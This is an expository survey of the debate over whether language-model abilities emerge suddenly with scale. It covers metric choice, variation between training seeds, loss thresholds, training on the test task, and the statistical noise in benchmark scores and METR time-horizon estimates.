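Schaeffer and colleagues also warn about multiple comparisons. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, and they multiply these by about 40 metrics and 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, though they give the total as about a million. Some of these could look emergent by chance.

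The paper concludes, more cautiously than its title suggests, only that earlier claims had not shown real jumps. It explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

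### Which score matters

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei defended exact match because it measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. He argued that 37 may be closer than −2.591 but is still wrong, and that any scheme for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. For example, if each digit is a token, 978 and 376 have the same edit distance from 378, because each has one wrong digit. They get equal credit even though 376 is much closer in value.

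Wei is right about usefulness. A program that works 90% of the time is far more useful than one that works 11% of the time, even if the per-token accuracy of the model that wrote it rose only from 80% to 99%. But this doesn't settle whether something changed abruptly inside the model, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues dispute. The two sides also partly use different definitions. Wei's requires only that small models lack the ability and that it can't be predicted from them, while Schaeffer and colleagues mean a sharp and unpredictable change in the model's outputs, so an ability can meet Wei's definition without meeting theirs. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still treats it as an open question whether such an ability should count as emergent, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

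Wei's stronger objection is that a smooth metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict when exact-match scores would rise sharply, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any metric allowed this. His own team had the loss curves for small models and could not use them to predict the jump. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to tell which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

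The computer scientist Boaz Barak explains why this is hard in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), an essay on his blog, Windows on Theory. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete jumps gradually higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially those that need a long chain of reasoning, are like a row of hurdles, because one failed step can ruin the result. The steps in addition are easy to identify, but for a task that no model can yet do, nobody may know what the steps are until a model has solved it. So even if we could perfectly forecast a larger model's loss, we might not know which new tasks it could do. This undercuts Schaeffer's remark about seeing artificial general intelligence coming, because the smooth metric can only serve as a warning if it is chosen beforehand.

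A few months after Wei's reply, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a forecast in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They agreed with Wei that replacing exact match misses the point, and with Schaeffer and colleagues that ordinary tests are too coarse. They kept the strict scoring and had each model attempt a question repeatedly, up to about 100,000 times, until it succeeded once or twice. Dividing successes by attempts estimates the success rate, even if it is as low as 1 in 100,000.

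Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. On tasks where ordinary tests gave only scores of zero, success rates rose steadily with model size and followed the same kind of curve that Schaeffer and colleagues had derived. One of the tasks was guessing a film from emojis, a standard example of an emergent ability. Before training the 2.4-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues used the smaller models to predict how well it would write code, and the result differed from the forecast by 0.05%.

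This answers Wei's challenge for at least one task, although extrapolating to 2.4 billion parameters is much easier than extrapolating to GPT-3. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a model that knows nothing soon succeeds by guessing. On some tasks, scores rose smoothly but faster than the curve, accelerating with model size in a way that a chain of independent steps could not explain. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models may develop additional internal mechanisms for such tasks.

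### Tasks that stayed sharp

Some sudden jumps don't depend on an all-or-nothing metric. Wei and colleagues scored three BIG-bench tasks in which models write out an answer, using every metric the benchmark provided, including several that give partial credit. All three tasks still showed sharp jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that giving partial credit doesn't make a metric linear. In their simulations, ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures the overlap between an answer and one or more reference texts, drops steeply when the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%.

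That reply doesn't apply to loss itself, which is continuous and requires no threshold. On three writing tasks with LaMDA, Wei and colleagues found that loss improved even among the small models, but noticeably faster from about the model size at which the score began to rise sharply. The change in rate was slight for arithmetic and large for converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta that the literature contains other discontinuities under continuous metrics, and that not all of the jumps can be a mirage.

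A falling loss can also be a misleading sign of growing skill. On the three multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, larger models gave more probability to both the right and the wrong answers, because their predictions became less extreme. The two probabilities diverged only beyond a certain model size, which was when the scores rose. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports a similar pattern for six breakthrough tasks, where the gap between right and wrong options began to widen only once a model had become good enough at predicting text in general. Before that point, the smooth improvement in loss reflected something other than a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

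The Brier score has the same weakness. A model that picks one of two options at random and gives it a probability of 90% has an average Brier score of 0.41. If it learns to give both options 50%, the score improves to 0.25, although the model is no better at telling which option is right. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA could have come from this kind of change.

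Loss can improve smoothly with model size while the answers change abruptly. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* describes asking models of different sizes who the first and second presidents of the United States were. Tiny models gave no significant weight to any correct answer. Mid-sized models answered with a president's name, but gave George Washington both times. Only models larger than these got both right. The loss on the correct answers improved smoothly throughout, yet most people would say that the mid-sized models did not know who the second president was.

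Some tasks may have a true minimum model size. Wei and colleagues speculated that a problem with a certain number of sequential steps might require a network with at least that many layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) later described one such problem, a retrieval task that a model with too few layers cannot solve, whatever the metric. The task is artificial, and the number of layers can only change in whole steps, so the result shows that such thresholds are possible but not that any of the 137 abilities has one.

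The bends in LaMDA's loss are better evidence about real tasks, but they come from a few models that differed in more than size. The 29-billion-parameter version was trained on 132 billion tokens and the 137-billion-parameter version on 674 billion. Without several training runs at each size, it is also impossible to tell a real bend from a lucky run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* later used 200 to 250 runs per size for this reason, on models small enough to train that many times.

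## 2024 to 2026: which sudden abilities survive better tests

Changing the metric removed some apparent jumps but not others. Later studies changed other parts of the experiment by training many models of each size, comparing models by loss instead of size, or giving every model the same practice before the test.

### Many training runs at each size

Plots of ability against model size usually show one training run per size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each network size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the distribution of results had two peaks. Some runs did well on the longer numbers, others mostly failed, and few fell in between.

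An invented example shows how this can create a jump. Suppose a run either learns a skill and scores 100%, or fails and scores 0%. Over six model sizes, the chance of learning it rises steadily: 5%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%. The average score over many runs rises the same way, but a developer who trains one model of each size sees only scores of 0% or 100%. The six scores have a 55% chance of forming a single clean step, with every model up to some size at 0% and every larger one at 100%. In nearly all other cases, the score drops at least once as the models get bigger. The step is real in the sense that one model has the skill and the next smaller one lacks it, but its position depends partly on luck, and a second set of runs could put it somewhere else.

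Zhao and colleagues found much the same in their addition networks. The most common score across runs jumped at a certain network size, while the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. On a similar counting task, the runs with seed 93 showed a sudden jump as size increased, while those with seed 205 showed a nearly straight line.

Successful addition runs did appear abruptly once the networks had three layers, and on the counting task one-layer networks always failed on longer sequences, however wide they were. These look like true minimum sizes, but most runs succeed only at much larger sizes. The two peaks also remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer.

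Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much. For a test on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the team instead took existing Qwen2.5 models, reset part of each one at random and trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mix, the 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it had not learned to give a valid answer, and the other scored 25% (chance level) or more. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better. Size alone may not explain the difference, because the larger model went through the data five times and the smaller one only twice. The split also mostly reflects whether a model had learned the answer format, which is a modest ability.

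*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided resetting models by using Pythia, a public family of language models with ten training runs from different random seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs learned it at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied with the seed.

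Within a single training run, the probability of the right token jumped between one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and the next. Baherwani and colleagues traced this to attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens a model draws on. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, they recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence of a sudden internal change, though it comes from models far smaller than today's and mainly from single prompts.

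Ordinary benchmark scores also vary between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight different seeds. Averages over many tasks vary less. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model's average score varied by only half a point across three seeds.

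Error bars usually cover only the uncertainty from which questions happen to be on the test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project where that error was ±3.4 points and the variation between training runs was about twice as large. Combining the two gives roughly ±7.6 points. For the largest models, nobody knows how much results vary between training runs, because measuring it would mean paying to train the same model several times.

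### Loss in place of model size

Size is a poor guide to how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a large one trained on little. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted scores against pretraining loss, a measure of the model's prediction error on the general text it first learns from. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens.

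On each of 12 English and Chinese tasks, the three models scored about equally well at equal loss, whatever their size. Scores improved from the start on eight tasks, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

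This is better evidence of a real threshold than the earlier plots against size, because dozens of checkpoints fill the gaps between models and the threshold is at the same loss for models of different sizes. Continuous metrics did not remove it on MMLU or C-Eval, where the probability of the right answer also began to rise only once the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors for all four options, did improve earlier, but no further than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each option a probability of 25%. The early improvement therefore came from less confident guessing. RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start, so the format and the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues suggest that the exam and maths questions are simply harder.

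The threshold is a bend in the curve, after which scores rise gradually. It can still look like a leap when a developer has only a few model sizes. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with model size N as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the level that loss approaches in very large models. A threshold at loss η therefore corresponds to a model size of N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). Suppose L∞ is 1.7, α is 0.3 and a model with one billion parameters has a loss of 2.7. Loss then reaches 2.2 at about 10 billion parameters. A developer with models of 1, 3 and 30 billion parameters would find two at chance and one above it, with no sign of the bend in between.

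Only the three large models got past the threshold, while the 28 smaller ones that Du and colleagues trained all stayed close to chance on the four tasks. The result rests on three training runs, one per size, so it can't show how much the threshold varies with the seed. The 2.2 threshold is not a general constant, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in toy models, where abilities appeared at about the same loss at most sizes.

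Du and colleagues did not try continuous metrics on GSM8K. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) later measured how well models predicted the text of correct answers on a group of tasks that included GSM8K. Results for all model sizes fell on a single curve against loss, and the measure remained informative where accuracy was near zero. This suggests that models make some hidden progress before accuracy rises, although a model can get better at predicting the wording of a solution without getting better at finding one.

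Once researchers know the loss at which an ability appears, they can estimate which future models will have it. That doesn't solve Barak's problem of forecasting abilities that no model has yet shown.

### Equal practice before the test

Models with the same loss or size may have had different amounts of training on the kind of question in a test. A developer might add exam-style questions to the training data, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between models misleading.

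The researchers tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a percentage point on both benchmarks.

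Practice also changed where abilities seemed to appear. Among the older models, MMLU scores took off at ever smaller amounts of training computation as the amount of practice increased:

| Practice examples | Computation at which scores leave chance level (operations) | Variation in scores explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
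| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

The line in the last column relates accuracy to the logarithm of computation. After practice on 64,000 examples, the line fitted well and the take-off point had fallen to about a twenty-third of its original level. These results all use accuracy as the metric. Switching to the Brier score without the practice did not remove the sharp rise on MMLU.

Much of what the models learned from practice was how to answer multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, the model normally picks one of four options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried a "cloze" version, in which they checked which answer the model rated the most likely continuation of the question. Scores then rose more smoothly with computation, and the newer models' lead fell from 7 points to 1. This fits the results for the two groups in the Qwen2.5 experiment. It may also explain part of the loss threshold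 on MMLU and C-Eval, though not the early progress on RACE.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, since 600,000 maths problems can teach a model both mathematics and the style of the test. A test after fine-tuning measures how readily a model can acquire a skill, while the original test measures whether it already has it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses this difference to predict when larger models will manage a task without fine-tuning, by fine-tuning smaller models that still fail it.

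**Leaked questions are a separate problem.** If test questions get into the training data, which is called contamination, a model can score well by repeating memorised answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether contamination or familiarity with the multiple-choice format better explained newer models' leads. They used ARC, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In the usual cloze form, which doesn't list the answer options, newer models had no significant lead on either test. When the options were listed, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers should have helped in both forms, so familiarity with the format is the likelier cause. After practice on other multiple-choice questions, the leads shrank to about one point.

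Developers look for contamination by comparing their training data with the test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can't rule out training on the test task, because practice questions can help without resembling any particular test question.

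Unequal practice can also produce a false level jump, in which a whole generation of models scores above the old trend. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much the best scores at each level of computation had risen since November 2023. Giving the models equal practice reduced this rise from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. The adjustment needs suitable practice material, which may not exist for a new benchmark. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no separate training data and that made model rankings on two maths benchmarks more similar.

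### How often scores follow a smooth curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study by how scores changed as loss fell. On 18 of them, or 39%, scores followed a simple, predictable curve. Each of the other 28 showed one of five irregular patterns: scores got worse, changed direction, improved with a lot of scatter, had no clear trend, or rose in an S-shaped "breakthrough".

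Breakthroughs are only one of the five patterns, so the 61% is not a rate of sudden abilities. Some of the irregularity is probably also noise. Lourie and colleagues did not estimate how many tasks would have looked irregular if every underlying trend had been smooth, so there is no null model to compare the 39% with.

The same task can also show different patterns in different experiments. A second study included ten of the tasks but used different model designs and prompts. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first study but improved smoothly in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, where the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

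Poor tuning is another source of irregularity, especially in small models. Before training, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, searched for good settings for models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They could not reliably fit a scaling law, even for loss, when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but they got an accurate one with 256.

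Larger models were less sensitive to tuning. The share of combinations of settings that came close to the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tunes every size equally carelessly, small models will therefore tend to fall further short of their best achievable loss than large ones, and progress with size will look steeper than it is. The study concerns loss, so it doesn't show on how many of the 28 irregular tasks performance would improve smoothly with better tuning.

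### Testing against an explicit null model

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints of OLMo3, an open language model, to test several ordinary explanations for sudden changes during training rather than across model sizes. In one test, the prompt contained solved sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer was 8. A model that only continued the pattern would answer 4. The 32-billion-parameter version got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

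Wen and colleagues tested three null hypotheses. The first was that all scores fluctuate like this, but scores on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout training. The second was that the metric exaggerated the change, but the swings remained when they compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. The third was that training always makes a model fluctuate from step to step, but one additional step hardly changed the answers, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general methods and simple pattern-copying compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which one prevails. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence against the null hypotheses.

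Such swings could easily distort a study of model size. If a smaller model had failed the test throughout, comparing the two at 2.17 trillion tokens would have suggested that the ability appears with scale, while comparing them at 2.19 trillion would have suggested that size made no difference. The questions were designed to mislead the model, though, and the stable results on common datasets suggest that most benchmark scores are less prone to such swings.

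For jumps across model sizes, *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a direct test of the metric explanation. Researchers would fit a smooth curve to a continuous score in the smaller models, use it to predict the size at which the all-or-nothing score should jump, and compare the prediction with the size at which the jump occurs. A test like this needs enough model sizes. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) declares gradual scaling of one emotional skill "definitively falsified", but its fitted curves within a model family use only three sizes, so one unusually good or bad model could hide a smooth trend. It also treats any sufficiently large gap between neighbouring models as a break, but a steep, smooth trend would produce such gaps too.

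Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied when tiny two-layer models learn to copy repeated sequences in an artificial language. In 30 runs that differed only in their seed, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An attention head that tracks the previous token always formed first, typically 975 steps earlier. Howe turned this into a fixed forecasting rule, which predicted the time of appearance to within a 300-step window in 19 of 20 new runs with altered models or languages. Howe also measured false alarms directly by training models that could not acquire the ability.

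The rule gave no false alarms in ten runs whose training data contained no repetition. Howe then designed a language in which tracking the previous token was useful for another reason, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where copying was impossible. When the rule also required an early improvement in copying, it gave no false alarms in 20 such runs across the two languages, which is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 14%. The combined rule also depends on knowing which internal change precedes the ability, which nobody yet knows for most abilities of large models.

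## 2024 to 2026: measuring the noise in scores and time horizons

For a long time, few evaluators measured the noise in their tests, even though this takes far less compute than measuring the variation between training runs. Miller observed in 2024 that AI companies put the best score in bold without necessarily testing whether its lead was statistically significant.

### Repeated answers and related questions

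If a model answers each of n questions K times, the standard error combines the luck of the questions with the randomness of the answers:

SE² = (V + W/K)/n

V is how much the model's success rate varies from one question to the next, and W is the average variance of a single answer around that rate. Extra attempts reduce only the part of the total variance that comes from W. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. Two attempts per question then cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions.

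Miller advises against removing the randomness by making the model always give its most likely answer. On a true-or-false test, this turns a 60% chance of being right into 100% and a 40% chance into zero. W falls to zero, but V triples to 1/4. The total is the same as with one random answer per question, and extra attempts no longer reduce it.

The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated, but they often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has about 9,600 questions on 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. The clustered standard error allows for this:

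SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different questions i and j in the same group, with each pair counted in both orders. Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. If results within a group are unrelated, the products tend to cancel out. If they are identical, the whole group counts as one question. Miller measured the difference on Anthropic's models:

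| Benchmark | What the questions in a group share | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | A passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | The same maths problem in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP, the clustered standard error is three times the ordinary one, so the benchmark's 9,600 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones. In an unpaired comparison of two models, a 2-point lead would be more than three standard errors by the ordinary formula but only about one by the clustered formula.

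### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' question-by-question results. Suppose one model gets 60% of 500 questions right and another gets 63% of the same 500 right. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The standard error of the difference is 3.1 points if we ignore the pairing, and 1.9 points if we account for it and r is 0.6.

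Pairing helps because it sets aside the questions on which the models agree, which don't show which model is better. With these scores and that correlation, both models are right on 260 questions and both are wrong on 145. Of the other 95, the first model alone gets 40 right and the second alone gets 55. If the models were equally good, these 95 would split like coin tosses, and the two counts would typically differ by √95, or just under 10 questions. The actual difference is 15, only about one and a half times as large, so the 3-point lead could still be luck, even with pairing. The lead would need about 800 questions of this kind to be significant.

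An analyst who has only the two published totals can't calculate r and has to use the larger error.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Much of the recent impression that AI is accelerating comes from a single chart, as Lee observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The chart plots the time horizon, a measure devised by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's working time, which is usually much shorter than a person's.

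The current version uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which would take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If it has no such times for a task, it uses an estimate of how long the task would take a person. Each model attempts each task about six to eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails.

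METR next fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task of length t, the predicted chance of success is:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), β averaged roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, with logarithms to base 2. Each doubling of the task length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For a model with a one-hour horizon, this slope gives:

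| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which in this case is only about 12 minutes.

All the tasks influence the curve, so results on tasks far from the horizon can move the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but got a horizon of only 59 minutes. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours. The post counts six samples in that range, most of them from cybersecurity contests.

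To find the margin of error, METR resamples its data. It draws families of related tasks at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to each resampled data set and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. METR samples by family first because the 230 tasks come from only about 80 families, and this serves the same purpose as Miller's clustered errors.

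The choice of tasks widens this interval more than the randomness of the attempts does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always completed about a third of these tasks and always failed another third, so its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third.

The intervals around time horizon estimates have historically run from about half the estimate to twice the estimate. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, the author sees little sense in asking whether a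 new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### Changes of software and tasks

Repeating a test doesn't remove systematic differences in how evaluators run it. A model needs a prompt, a budget for how much text it may produce, and a scaffold, which is the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. If one model gets a better scaffold or a larger budget than another, it has that advantage on every attempt. METR tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable scaffold and checks that the budget was sufficient. This helps to show every model at its best, but a higher score can then come partly from a better scaffold.

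When METR moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to a widely used system called Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks with both. The estimated horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Using paired tests on the task scores, METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria than with Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was a third longer with Inspect, but this difference was not significant. If horizons double every 131 days, an increase of a third is equivalent to about eight weeks of progress, though here the model had not changed.

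METR also tested each task separately and found a significant difference between the two systems on only three. In 170 tests at a false-positive rate of 5%, chance alone would produce about eight, though fewer would be expected here because METR's intervals were conservative. When METR ran three of the models on an expanded set of tasks, the two systems gave nearly the same time horizons, including 116 and 119 minutes for o3. The software change therefore explains little of the change in METR's results.

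The choice of tasks mattered more. Version 1.1 of METR's task suite, released in early 2026, has 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring was faulty. The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

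The new tasks also made the trend steeper. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old results for the earliest models.

Whether a new model counts as a level jump can depend on which version of METR's task set is used to calculate the trend. Horizons grow about 4.6-fold a year at the old post-2023 rate and 6.9-fold at the new one, so a model with six times the previous year's horizon would be above the old trend but below the new one. METR considers the new set of tasks better overall but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity, because METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

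### Estimates near the limit of the test

A fitted curve is most reliable when the test includes many tasks on both sides of the horizon. By early 2026, the best models were completing most of METR's long tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. The estimated horizons for these models therefore depended increasingly on the shape of the fitted curve.

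One consequence was a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. Its software included a penalty on steep slopes, a common technique called regularization, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and the test contains few longer ones. With a slope of 0.6, its 50% horizon would be about 5 hours, but with a slope of 0.5 it would be nearly 7. For a weak model that completes only 20% of one-hour tasks, the shallower slope instead lowers the horizon from 12 minutes to 9. The mistake therefore tended to overstate the horizons of strong models and understate those of weak ones. METR's study of its modelling choices reports that correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

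The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That was still twice the horizon of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, in a comment quoted by Lee, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

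METR's study shows how much the 12-hour figure depends on modeling choices. The logistic curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails very short tasks. Opus 4.6 sometimes did, which made the fitted slope shallower and lengthened its 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the results were strictly better. Other reasonable curves reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

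A few tasks had an even larger effect. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the difference came from public machine-learning tasks that involve optimizing something. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. The scores could reflect a real improvement at one kind of work, but they are narrow evidence for a claim about general ability.

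This matters for whether Opus 4.6 was a level jump. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and came out two and a half months earlier. With a doubling time of 131 days, we would expect about 7.5 hours by the time of Opus 4.6. A horizon of 12 hours is about three months ahead of that, but 7 hours 11 minutes is almost exactly on the trend. (The calculation starts from a single uncertain estimate, so it is only a rough guide.)

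The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts by its professionals are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest listed times therefore probably include many whose length was overestimated, and a model that completes them gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, refitted the curve many times and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks only. The method is unreliable, because adding as much noise as was already present sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. The correction made little difference for models before Opus 4.5, so it would reduce the apparent jump to newer models as well as their horizons.

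Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted in January that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. After the Opus 4.6 result, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, estimating its time horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The lower end of the interval is below the estimate for Opus 4.6, so these figures alone aren't enough to determine how large the step between the two models was.

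### How much the trend can tell us

Uncertainty about individual models matters less for the long-run trend, because horizons have grown from seconds to hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take people through the calculation. This widened the intervals for individual models by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged.

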